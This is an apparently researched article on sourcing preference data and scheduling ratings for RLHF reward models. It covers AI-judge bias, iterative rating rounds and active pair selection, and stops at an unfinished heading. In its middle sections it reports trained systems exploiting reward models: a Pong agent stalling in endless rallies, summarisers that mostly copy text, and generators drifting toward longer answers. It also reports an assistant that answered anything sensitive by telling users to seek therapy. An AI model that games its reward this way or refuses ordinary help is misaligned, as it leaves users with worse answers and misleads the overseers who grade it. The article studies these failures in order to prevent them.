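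It can be hard to trace the source of the preference data behind a borrowed reward model. *WorldPM* lists UltraFeedback, a popular public dataset, among "human preference datasets", and *VPO* describes it in similar terms, but *VPO* also explains that GPT-4 assigned the dataset's scores, on a scale from 1 to 10. A developer who borrows a reward model trained on UltraFeedback is therefore relying on GPT-4's scores, along with any errors the reward model made in learning them.

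### Pairs with a known order

Sometimes nobody has to judge a pair, because the way the developer made it determines which output should win. Lambert's example is a prompt that asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer runs a model on the full prompt, then on the same prompt without the letter-g rule. The developer then pairs the two poems under the full prompt and labels the one written with the rule as chosen.

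Pairs built this way can supply information that ordinary comparisons miss. For example, when every answer to the tap water question recommends boiling, the developer could generate one answer with the correct fact in the prompt and one without it, then pair them under the user's original question. The two answers would then differ on the fact that matters. This method costs little beyond the computation, but it only works for qualities the developer can specify in advance.

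The order is easier to check in programming. Askell and colleagues took about 500,000 Python functions from public code, had models write new versions of each, and ran the original tests on them. They ranked versions that passed above versions that failed. They used only model-written code, because a reward model that compared human code with model code might learn to recognise who wrote the code rather than whether it worked. But selecting code with the resulting reward model worked only about as well as selecting it with a model trained to imitate correct code. In some cases, choosing from more samples made the selected code worse.

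A reward model may learn to recognise who wrote an output instead of judging its quality. In another experiment, Askell and colleagues replaced the less popular Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a model. On two tests that contained model-written text, pre-training on these pairs worked better than the usual kind, but it showed no consistent advantage on tests of purely human text. Askell and colleagues suspect that the advantage came from the model-written text in the tests. In a flywheel, the generator writes both outputs, so an ability to spot machine writing would not help to rank them.

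Preference pairs can also come from versions of a text written at different levels of some quality. *PrefPalette* (2025) describes a method that takes 100 comments from each of 680 Reddit communities and has a model rewrite each one at five levels of a quality such as supportiveness. The five versions of each comment make ten ordered pairs, which gives 680,000 pairs for each quality. A reward model trained on the supportiveness pairs learns to measure supportiveness, but not how much a given community wants it. To learn that, the method uses another 6.8 million pairs ordered by upvotes.

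The reward model also trains on any unintended difference between the two outputs. Lambert notes that the goldfish poem written without the rule was also a worse poem. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to prefer better poems and ignore the letter g, and it would still rank the training pairs correctly.

### Recent starts with little data

Three recent projects combined these sources and started from small sets of examples. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) set out to build a reward model for creative writing that compares two texts, writes a critique and then scores each from 0 to 10. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet critique 1,000 pairs that already had preference labels, showing it each pair in both orders. Claude gave the higher score to whichever text came first about 60% of the time.

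Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have favoured the first text half the time. If we ignore ties, a rate of 60% means that Claude was about 20 percentage points more likely to be right when the better text came first. Jia and colleagues kept a pair only if Claude agreed with the known label in both orders. This left 500 pairs, or 1,000 training examples counting both orders. They trained the reward model on these examples for one pass to prepare it for reinforcement learning.

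The filter removes answers that depended on position, but it also removes every pair on which Claude consistently disagreed with the label. Those are the pairs that could have given the new reward model information that Claude's judgments lacked. The 500 pairs also came from an in-house collection of about 200,000 preferences. The team had already used a reward model trained on that whole collection to pick out pairs with a clear winner, so a developer with no labels could not have made the same selection.

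*CE-RM* trains a reward model that first writes criteria for a prompt and then scores each answer against them. Its training data came from the harder pairs in a public preference dataset, those that a small language model misjudged or was unsure about. Qwen3-Max, a much stronger model, wrote three sets of criteria for each prompt and scored both answers three times under each set. A pair qualified only if, under each set of criteria, every score for the preferred answer was higher than every score for the rejected one, which makes 27 comparisons in total. The pairs that passed supplied about 2,200 worked evaluations for the first stage of training, and a looser version of the filter supplied about 5,700 pairs for reinforcement learning.

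The resulting 4-billion-parameter reward model outperformed many larger models trained on far more data. It scored 89.0% on RewardBench and 74.6% on the harder RewardBench 2. Its teacher, Qwen3-Max, scored 90.6% and 79.8% with the same approach. One might expect the smaller model to fall slightly short, since the teacher's judgments decide which pairs it trains on.

RLTHF, by Xu and colleagues, asks people to label only the pairs that GPT-4o probably got wrong. GPT-4o first labels every pair in a random quarter of the dataset, and a reward model trains on those labels. The reward model then scores the same pairs. If it scores GPT-4o's chosen answer much higher than the rejected one, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If the gap is small or negative, the label is suspect. The method reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the next most suspect pairs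 to people. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the machine labels that look reliable.

Each round asks people to label 4% of the quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. On HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels alone to 89.6% once people had labelled 6% of the full dataset (about 9,700 pairs). On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% labelled (about 6,500 pairs). How the team used the labels mattered as much as how many it collected. In a separate test on HH-RLHF that started from a weaker judge's labels, five rounds of human labels raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7% when the team repeated the human labels and left out doubtful machine labels. Without either step, accuracy reached only 75.8%.

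These accuracy figures come with a large caveat, because the "human" labels were existing labels edited using a reward model. According to the appendix, the team trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, and the team treated the edited labels as the truth throughout. The edits have some justification, since training on the edited labels produced better generators than training on the originals, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the edits also make the labels easier for another reward model to predict. In real use, people would disagree with each other as usual, and 6% of the labels would probably achieve less.

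### Cost, closeness and bias compared

| Source | Cost | Closeness to the new generator's outputs | Bias it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, then paid comparisons | Highest; about $500,000 for a small contract | High if raters compare the new generator's outputs | Tastes of the raters and of whoever wrote their instructions |
| Public votes | Almost free | Low; mostly human writing | Length, popularity and the culture of the forum |
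| Free public tool | Computation, hosting and policing | High if the tool runs the new generator | Tastes of volunteers; attractive images over accurate ones |
| Labels from another model | Low | High | Position of the answer, and the judge's own tastes and gaps in knowledge |
| Borrowed reward model | Lowest | High for the outputs, but the model may never have seen anything like them | Whatever its original raters liked, often hard to trace |
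| Pairs with a known order | Low | High if the new generator writes both outputs | Unintended differences between the two outputs |

A developer with little money can combine several of these sources. Public votes can give the reward model a general start, another model can label the new generator's outputs, and people can check the labels that look doubtful. Hu and colleagues similarly suggest using AI labels or open data early on and their slower human review process later.

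Combining sources does not correct a bias that they share. Forum voters and paid raters favour longer answers, and language-model judges are known to do the same, which is why Xu and colleagues asked theirs to favour concise ones. If all three sources favour answer C, the long and confident procedure for boiling lead out of water, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. The developer can correct for this bias with pairs of known order that match short correct answers with long wrong ones, but must first suspect that the bias exists.

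## When are new ratings needed as the generator changes?

Every source in the previous section can supply ratings before training begins. But training changes what the generator produces, so the developer has to decide whether to pay for ratings of the new outputs too. In early experiments, ratings collected at the start were enough for some tasks, but in others the system learned unwanted behavior from them.

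### Where training takes the generator

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common, whether they are good or the reward model has overrated them. Suppose that answer C, the procedure for boiling lead out of water, makes up one in 1,000 of the original generator's answers, and that the reward model scores it 1.1 points above the rest. When β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of C by e^5.5, or about 245, so C becomes roughly one answer in five. If raters compare 1,000 random pairs from the original generator, about two will contain C, compared with about 355 if the pairs come from the trained generator. For the same money, the developer gets nearly 180 times as many comparisons involving C, where they are most needed.

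Rating the current generator's outputs exposes the reward model's overestimates quickly but may never expose its underestimates. If the reward model scores an excellent answer too low, training makes that answer rarer, so raters see it less often.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) shows how unreliable reward model scores become as training continues. Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained generators against one reward model and checked the results with the other. The two gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the one held back. Both were trained on judgments from the same group of raters about the same kinds of output, so the gap depended on which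 comparisons each was trained on. This test can't detect errors that the two reward models share.

Bai and colleagues give three reasons why their reward models are less accurate on better outputs: good outputs are harder to tell apart, the data contain few of them, and two high-scoring outputs tend to have similar scores. New ratings can directly fix only the shortage of good outputs in the data.

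An early version of their assistant gave poor replies to sensitive messages after training pushed it to the edge of the rated data. To collect ratings on harmful requests, the team had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the more harmful of two answers. This made the conversations more harmful as they went on, so the data contained few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Training then pushed the generator's harmlessness scores to the top of the range found in the data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within their range. The generator began to give the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as telling users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. The team partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have raters choose the best reply in future.

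### Robots and video games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared ratings collected only early in training with ratings collected throughout, before anyone applied the method to large language models. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play seven Atari games. Raters watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened. The agent and the reward model trained at the same time, and raters kept receiving clips of the agent's recent behaviour.

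Some comparisons still had to be collected before the agent was trained. These made up a quarter of the comparisons on the robot tasks and 500 of the 5,500 in the games. The rate of new comparisons then fell as training went on. In the games, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones had enough influence. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

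Christiano and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. For these tests, a program replaced the raters and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The changes were:

- **Early comparisons only.** The reward model learned from comparisons gathered at the start of training. It performed poorly, and the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely.
- **Random clips.** The full method chose pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed. On some tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better.
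- **Single frames in place of clips.** The team tried this only on the robots, and would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results.
- **True scores in place of comparisons.** On the robots, learning from comparisons worked much better. In the games, neither was consistently ahead.
- **A single reward model.** This replaced the usual average of three, and the program compared randomly chosen clips.
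- **No penalty on large parameter values.** The penalty normally helps to prevent overfitting. The paper presents the results of this change and the previous one only as learning curves.

The best-known failure came from Pong, a game in which two players hit a ball back and forth. With only early comparisons, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept up extremely long rallies by repeating the same movements. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained player constantly misses the ball and seldom wins a point, so its clips provide much less information about winning points than about losing them.

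The program's labels were always correct, so rater error can't explain the failure. More labels of the same early play probably wouldn't have helped much. But unlike an untrained game player, which presses buttons at random, a language model has already learned to write before anyone rates it. Some of its early outputs are likely to be reasonable, so new ratings may be less necessary for text than they were for Pong.

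### Style and summaries

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of comparison on text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They used a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and labellers hired through Scale AI chose the best of four outputs. In two style tasks, GPT-2 continued a passage from a book, and labellers chose the happiest or the most vividly descriptive continuation. In two other tasks, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles.

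With early collection, labellers judged only the original GPT-2's outputs. With continuing collection, they also judged outputs from the generator being trained, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during training. After the initial batch, labellers provided three quarters of the remaining labels in the first half of training.

The team then asked labellers to compare the finished generators on 1,024 inputs per task, with three people judging each input.

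| Task | Labels used for each generator | Inputs on which continuing collection won |
|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

Ziegler and colleagues give the Reddit figure as 71% in their introduction but 64% in their results table. With either figure, labellers preferred summaries from the model trained with continuing collection of ratings, but they had no clear preference on the style tasks.

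On the style tasks, increasing the early labels from 5,000 to 20,000 barely helped. The generator trained on 20,000 won 52% of comparisons for happiness and 53% for descriptiveness against the one trained on 5,000. The early labels still worked after the generator had moved well away from its starting point. On the happiness task, the target KL divergence was 10, which corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in the probability of a typical continuation. The labels probably remained useful because a happy sentence is recognisable in much the same way wherever it appears. Ziegler and colleagues note that language models can learn to classify sentiment from very few examples.

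A summary can invent a fact, swap two names or leave out the main point, and a new generator may make mistakes that the old one didn't. The generator trained on early labels often wrote inaccurate summaries.

The size of the advantage is uncertain, however, because results varied a lot between training runs. On Reddit posts, the generator trained with 60,000 continuing labels won only 40% of comparisons against one trained with 30,000. Doubling the data should not have made it worse, so chance probably moved this result by ten points or more. Continuing collection won on both summary tasks, but by margins only slightly larger than that.

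It also led the summarisers trained on 60,000 continuing labels to mostly copy, which the researchers hadn't wanted. They took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Copying made the summaries accurate, and the researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries to be free of unsupported claims, compared with 6 of 30 on each task for the original GPT-2. But labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news, although the researchers thought the human summaries captured the overall message better.

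The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copied sentences because this was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. If so, new ratings could not have corrected the generator, since labellers would have kept approving copied text.

Continuing to collect labels was also hard in practice. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers typically had to return labels about 30 minutes after the generator produced the outputs. A bug in any part of the system could stop all of it, and the team often had to switch back to early collection to find the fault. By the time Scale identified a careless labeller, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model.

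The changing generator also weakened the quality checks. Scale mixed in test questions with known answers, which used outputs from the original GPT-2. As training went on, the real questions looked less like the test questions, so a labeller could in principle tell them apart. The team had tried asking for ratings from 1 to 10, but labellers adjusted their standards as the outputs changed, so a 7 late in training did not mean the same as a 7 at the start.

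Ziegler and colleagues concluded that developers should instead collect ratings in separate rounds and leave the reward model unchanged while the generator trains. Developers then have time to check the labels and can work on one part of the system without running the others.

### Weekly batches for chat assistants

Bai and colleagues used this approach for a 52-billion-parameter assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with it and chose between two replies at each turn. The team trained the best generator they could, used it to collect more comparisons, and trained new reward models and generators on the old and new data combined. They repeated this about once a week for five weeks.

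Their helpfulness data came from three stages. About 44,000 comparisons used replies from an initial model not yet trained on preferences. Another 52,000 came from best-of-n sampling, usually with 16 replies per prompt, and 22,000 came from generators that the team updated weekly. The final reward model, trained on all three, was 74% accurate on new pairs from the initial model, 70% on pairs from best-of-n sampling and 67% on pairs from the updated generators.

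Bai and colleagues take the falling accuracy as a sign that better replies are harder to tell apart. There were also fewer comparisons from the updated generators, which may have contributed. Whatever the cause, the reward model was least accurate on the outputs most like those it would score next, even after training on thousands of them.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants from this process to earlier ones, but the later assistants also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for this, the team trained two assistants with the same settings and the same total number of comparisons. One learned from the 44,000 initial comparisons, and the other learned from a mixture of about 15,000 from each stage. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

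This is good evidence that ratings of better outputs are more useful than the same number of ratings of early ones, but weaker evidence for updating the generator every week. A third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, which needs a reward model but no retraining of the generator, and the test can't separate the effect of this sampling from that of the weekly updates. Bai and colleagues also think their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been more reliable.

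The team also worried that collecting ratings this way could make a good kind of reply disappear from the data altogether, because reinforcement learning makes a generator's outputs less varied. To partly address this, the team gave crowdworkers several generators at once, taken from different points in training and different weeks. This also let the team measure whether the newer generators were better.

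New conversations mattered as well as new replies. During training, the generator wrote only the last reply in conversations produced by other models. The scores of its replies in such conversations predicted that crowdworkers would prefer it much more often than they did. In the crowdworkers' tests, the models being compared had also written the earlier replies. When the team scored replies from those tests, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. Ratings from live use of the current generator therefore supply prompts that an old dataset lacks.

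*Llama 2* (2023) describes a much larger project at Meta, with over 1.4 million comparisons. The team collected them in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chat model with human feedback. Before training each new version, it gathered ratings of the latest one's answers, reasoning that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on outputs unlike its training data. The two answers in each pair came from different versions of the model, with different amounts of randomness, to keep them varied.

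Over 14 batches, raters increasingly found the two answers almost equally good. Reward models do worst on such pairs. Meta's helpfulness reward model was 80.7% accurate when raters called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they called it negligibly better or were unsure. Mistakes on close pairs do less harm, and the Llama 2 team considered accuracy on clearly different answers more important.

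The project also showed the value of keeping older data. Its third version was trained only on the best answers from the second, and became worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, the team added back the best answers from all previous ones and reported that this solved the problem. The team also kept public preference data in the reward model's training set because it saw no sign that the data did harm.

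Llama 2 improved from batch to batch, but the amount of data also grew, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using recent ratings. Meta kept the weekly schedule for at least part of Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a weekly update to the set of models that supplied answers for comparisons involving images.

### What a fixed dataset can't cover

The theoretical argument for new ratings starts from the number of possible outputs. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can in principle write about 10^940 different answers of 200 pieces each. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* argues that the usual methods are guaranteed to find the best generator only if their dataset covers this whole space evenly, which is impossible in practice.

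The developer doesn't need ratings that cover the whole space of answers if they can collect new ones as the generator changes. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure with two generators. One is the best the developer can train on the ratings so far. The other explores by giving answers that differ from the first generator's in ways the existing ratings cover poorly, while staying fairly close to it in KL divergence. Raters compare an answer from each, and the developer adds the new ratings to the old ones and trains both generators again.

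The simplest version of the theory assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as accuracy or politeness. A pair is then informative if its answers differ in a combination of features that rarely differed in earlier pairs. If every answer to the tap water question so far has recommended boiling, a new answer saying that boiling doesn't remove lead would make the next pair far more informative.

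Under these assumptions, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the procedure needs at most about

d rounds, with d/ε² comparisons in each

to produce at least one generator whose value is within ε of the best possible. The value here is the average true reward minus the KL penalty. Halving the permitted error ε requires four times as many comparisons per round but no more rounds. Doubling the number of features doubles both, so the total number of comparisons is again four times as large.

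The result depends on raters following the Bradley-Terry formula with the true reward. If they all approve of copied summaries, the procedure will efficiently find a generator that copies. Developers also can't calculate the uncertainty the procedure needs for a real language model, so they have to approximate it.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* also proves that a developer can learn efficiently from fixed data by using cautious scores, which are lower for outputs unlike the rated ones. These scores keep the generator near outputs that the data cover, but they may also steer it away from better outputs because nobody has rated anything like them.

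Dong and colleagues tested a practical version on an 8-billion-parameter model. In each of three rounds, the generator answered 20,000 prompts several times, and a reward model picked the best and worst answer to each. The team then trained the generator on these pairs with DPO. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers with a reference model's and adjusts the win rate for length. The trained generator won 31.3% of comparisons, while a version trained with ordinary DPO on existing pairs won 22.5% and the starting model won 10.2%.

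No person rated an answer during those three rounds. The reward model had learned from public datasets beforehand and stayed fixed, so the gain came from applying old preferences to new outputs. Ordinary DPO can't do this because it learns only from the pairs it is given. A developer using DPO might therefore get much of the benefit by scoring new outputs with an existing reward model before paying for new ratings. That will work only while the reward model's scores remain reasonable, and Dong and colleagues had noticed in early experiments that their generator was learning to write longer answers.

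### How close must the data be?

The PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, described earlier, show how much a mismatch between reward model and generator can cost. All of them started from the same generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Leaving out three reward models that the team had made deliberately poor, the average results on nine tasks were:

| Reward model used for training | Generator's average score |
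|---|---|
| None (starting generator) | 54.1 |
| Same model family, similar prompts | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same model family, different prompts | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Different starting model | 54.5 to 56.4 |

Malik and colleagues call the reward models from the same family "on-policy", which refers to the model each reward model was built from, not to when the ratings were collected. Their experiment therefore can't show how quickly ratings go out of date, but it does show that a reward model trained once, on a fixed dataset, can be enough for a useful round of training. The best-suited reward models raised the generator's score by about six points with no new ratings. However, Malik and colleagues reported the best point in each training run, so these figures would not show a later decline.

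The reward models built from a different starting model performed best at best-of-16 sampling but led to the smallest improvements in PPO. Distribution shift may partly explain this, since choosing the best of 16 outputs limits KL divergence to about 1.8, while PPO can take the generator much further from its starting point. Each reward model also slightly favoured text from its own family of models, which could matter more over a long training run than in a single choice. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from developers at Alibaba, similarly warns that scores on reward model tests don't accurately predict how good the trained generator will be.

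*CharacterFlywheel*, from Meta's work on conversational characters, provides more direct evidence about new ratings. It reports that reward models were only 50 to 60% accurate on later batches of ratings, where guessing would give 50%, and that they improved on each batch after training on it. The prompts and raters may also have differed in later batches, so the change in the generator's outputs may not fully explain the low accuracy.

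### When early ratings are enough

Early ratings are most likely to be enough when the first generator produces both good and bad examples of what the raters are judging, and when the same signs of quality will apply to later outputs. Ziegler's style tasks met both conditions, which is why 5,000 labels worked even though the generator changed a great deal. It also helps if the outputs change only a little, as in best-of-n sampling with a modest n or a single short round of training.

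Early ratings are likely to fail if the first generator almost never does what the developer wants. For example, ratings of the Pong player's early clips could not teach it to win points. New ratings also become more important when training leads the generator to make new kinds of mistakes, when users start having different conversations with it, or when the developer plans several rounds.

A developer can check whether the reward model is still accurate by collecting a small set of comparisons before paying for a full batch. Suppose the reward model scores the new generator's answers about 1.4 points higher than the old one's. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters should prefer the new answers about 80% of the time. If they choose them in only 240 of 400 comparisons, or 60%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, far too small to explain the 20-point gap. The reward model is overestimating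 the new answers, and the developer can add the 400 comparisons to its next training set.

A fall in pairwise accuracy is harder to interpret, because accuracy drops when answers become more alike, even if the reward model's scores are as good as possible. To find out whether more ratings would help, the developer can retrain the reward model on half of the new comparisons and see whether it improves on the other half.

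Neither check would have caught the copying summariser. Labellers preferred its summaries to the original GPT-2's more than 90% of the time, so a reward model that predicted a large improvement would have looked correct.

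## How is a round of generating, rating and retraining designed?

A developer who decides to pay for new ratings next has to plan the rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the loop as a short algorithm. It starts from a generator that has learned from human-written examples but not yet from preferences. With an extra step for choosing pairs, each round goes as follows:

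1. The latest generator writes several outputs for each prompt in a batch.
2. The developer chooses which two outputs for each prompt to show to raters.
3. Raters mark the better output in each pair.
4. The developer puts together a training set from this round's comparisons and perhaps earlier ones, and trains a new reward model on it.
5. The developer decides whether the new reward model will guide training alone or together with earlier ones.
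6. The developer picks a starting point for the generator, such as the original or the latest version, and trains it against the chosen reward. The result writes the outputs for the next round.

### Which outputs should people rate?

The simplest way to choose a pair for rating is to pick two outputs at random, but many random pairs teach the reward model very little. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues give the example of a prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative. The generator's 16 answers made 120 possible pairs. One pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would show only which wording the rater prefers. A choice between "positive" and "Neutral", another possible pair, would give information about which answer is right.

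A developer can find informative pairs before anyone rates them by training several reward models and looking for pairs they disagree on. Suppose ten reward models score answers to the tap water question. All ten predict that about 69% of raters will prefer A to B, but their predictions for the share who will prefer A to C range from 20% to 90%. Raters should see A and C, because their choice will show which of the ten models are wrong. If all ten had predicted an even split, the two answers might be equally good, and another rating would change little.

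Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared four ways of choosing pairs. Google's Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and each method picked two of them:

- Passive exploration picks two at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours high scores. It uses one reward model and picks each answer with a probability proportional to e^(score/τ), where a smaller τ favours the top answers more strongly.
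- Infomax picks the pair on which ten reward models disagree most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks one of the ten reward models at random and takes its top answer, then does the same again until it has two different answers.

Double Thompson sampling concentrates on answers that might be the best. If six of the ten models rank A first, three rank C first and one ranks D first, raters will compare A with C about 71% of the time. They will almost never see an answer that no model ranks first.

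Dwaracherla and colleagues simulated the raters with a larger reward model built on Gemini Pro. It judged 32 pairs of answers at a time, and they trained the smaller reward models on the latest 3,200 judgments. They then used each method's reward model to pick the best of 100 new answers, and measured how often the simulated rater preferred this pick to an ordinary answer. Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 random pairs with about a tenth as many comparisons. Boltzmann exploration was the best method they tried that used a single reward model.

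Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax gathers information whether or not it helps to find good answers. For example, it may use ratings to determine which of two bad answers is worse.

The generator in this experiment never changed, so the results concern only the reward model. Asghari and colleagues, from the same group at Google DeepMind, later tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma generator that learns as ratings arrive. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the raters. In the best version, the simulated rater chose between the two answers, out of 16, on which 100 small reward networks disagreed most. After every 64 choices, the team slightly updated both the generator and its reward model. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this generator matched one trained in a single round on 200,000 choices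 between the original generator's answers.

Better pairs explain only part of this tenfold saving. The generator also benefited from ratings of its own recent answers, and a version that updated just as often but chose pairs at random still did much better than the single round. The team extended fitted curves to project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but did not run an experiment of that size.

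The best-performing rule here was essentially infomax, which had fallen behind in the earlier study. One possible reason is that the answers now came from an improving generator, so there were fewer bad answers to waste ratings on.

### Pairs that are still undecided

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from a different goal, which is to predict the preferred answer in every pair. They argue that a developer should consider both the estimated gap between two scores and its margin of error. Take three pairs:

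| Pair | Estimated score gap | Margin of error | Could the true gap be zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | No |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | No |

Picking the pair with the widest margin of error would select pair 1, although its winner is already clear. Uncertainty sampling, a common rule that picks the pair with the smallest gap, would select pair 3, whose winner is also clear. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm subtracts the gap from the margin of error and picks the pair with the largest result, which is pair 2.

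They prove that this can save many labels. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small true gap ε and the rest with a true gap of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the widest-margin rule needs about d/ε² labels to settle every pair, because it keeps selecting pairs that are already settled. The new rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, the new rule needs about 200 labels instead of 10,000.

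On Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with batches of 50 and results averaged over 50 runs, the rule produced more accurate reward models than five alternatives, including random choice. Its reward models were also better at picking the best of eight answers from another generator, as judged by two public reward models, although some differences were within the margin of error. Zhao and Jun trained only a simple scoring layer on top of a fixed language model, and leave open how much the gains would help a generator trained on the result.

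The help will probably be smaller than the gain in accuracy. A score gap of 0.1 means raters prefer the better answer only 52.5% of the time. The rule would use half of its 200 labels to settle that one pair, even though raters would be almost as satisfied with a generator that gave the slightly worse answer.

### When a weak model's uncertainty misleads

At a cold start, disagreement between reward models means little, because they have hardly any data in common and their predictions differ mostly due to random starting values. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* cites several benchmarks in which random selection beat well-known selection methods when there were no earlier labels and few new ones. Many of those methods favour outliers, which produce a poor model that then makes poor selections. Zhao and Jun likewise found that uncertainty sampling lagged at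 the start but eventually came close to their own method.

The paper addresses the cold start by first ordering the items without labels. It uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the items differ most, then orders them along that direction. The method treats this order as provisional preferences and trains a first model on them. A simulated rater then judges the pairs for which the model's predictions are most uncertain.

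The paper tested this on five datasets, including footballers' market prices, national happiness rankings and household welfare. Before any ratings, the first model ordered between 79% and 87% of test pairs correctly. From 50 to 800 ratings, the method outperformed both random choice and uncertainty sampling that started from scratch.

These experiments did not include a generator, and the method may transfer poorly to one. Wealthier households tend to have more of many things at once, so the main direction of difference is a reasonable guide to welfare, but a chatbot's answers may differ most in length or format rather than quality. Principal component analysis also doesn't determine which end of the ordering is better, and a developer who picked the wrong end would turn 85% accuracy into 15%. For a generator, public votes or labels from another model are probably a better source of first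 preferences.

More ratings do not always make disagreement a good guide, because reward models can share a mistake. If the longer answer usually won in the comparisons used to train all ten models, all ten may confidently score answer C above A. Infomax would then skip the pair because the models agree. Double Thompson sampling would do better. Since every model ranks C first, it would pair C with a random answer after 30 failed attempts to find a second one. Raters who know about lead could then reject C. Methods that favour high scores generally have this advantage, because they show people the outputs that the reward model may be overrating.

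### Where random choice does as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the clearest negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained generators of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, in which a judge compares the current generator's own answers throughout training. In some runs, they used random pairs. In others, they first picked the prompts on which the generator's answers varied most, then the pairs with the largest gap between DPO's implied scores. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

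Active selection did not consistently increase how often the judge preferred the trained generator to the original. With Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, active and random selection did about equally well under a strong reward model, and random selection did better under GPT-5-mini. Active selection also made each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the generator take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues think that a modern pretrained model's answers are already so informative that random pairs are enough.

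Active selection did have one benefit, which was stability. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with the weak judge, random selection lowered its average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 12.4 points, with a standard deviation of 14.1, because some runs collapsed. Active selection lowered it by only 0.4 points. The difference was much smaller for the other generators.

This contradicts the Google results less directly than it may seem to. Oh and colleagues tested a rule that favours pairs with a large gap in implied score, where the generator already leans strongly one way, while the Google teams looked for disagreement between reward models. Oh and colleagues also used no separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues say that their attempts to do without one were not competitive. However, their simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which their reward models also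 assume, and real raters may not follow it as closely.

Results can also depend on the generator. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that an earlier active method for DPO did well on a Gemma model but worse than random selection on Llama-2. It also argues that extra computation usually costs far less than good human labels. If so, a twentyfold slowdown matters mainly when a machine supplies the labels, because people take much longer to judge a batch than a computer takes to select it.

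Raters also have to be able to judge the comparisons they are given. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the most informative comparisons can be the hardest to judge, such as a very bad output against an irrelevant one. If raters are effectively guessing, their answers add no information, however much the reward models' predictions differ. This may help explain why Christiano and colleagues found that choosing clips at random sometimes worked better than choosing those on which the predictions differed most.

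A sensible compromise is to rate random pairs in the first round and keep some random pairs in every later round. They also provide a test set for measuring the reward model's accuracy on ordinary outputs, which can't be measured with deliberately difficult pairs.

No selection method can help if all the outputs are poor. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta took the two answers in each pair from different models and encouraged raters to improve the winner by editing it or asking the model to revise it. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, the best of which was better than both original answers.

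### Should old comparisons stay?

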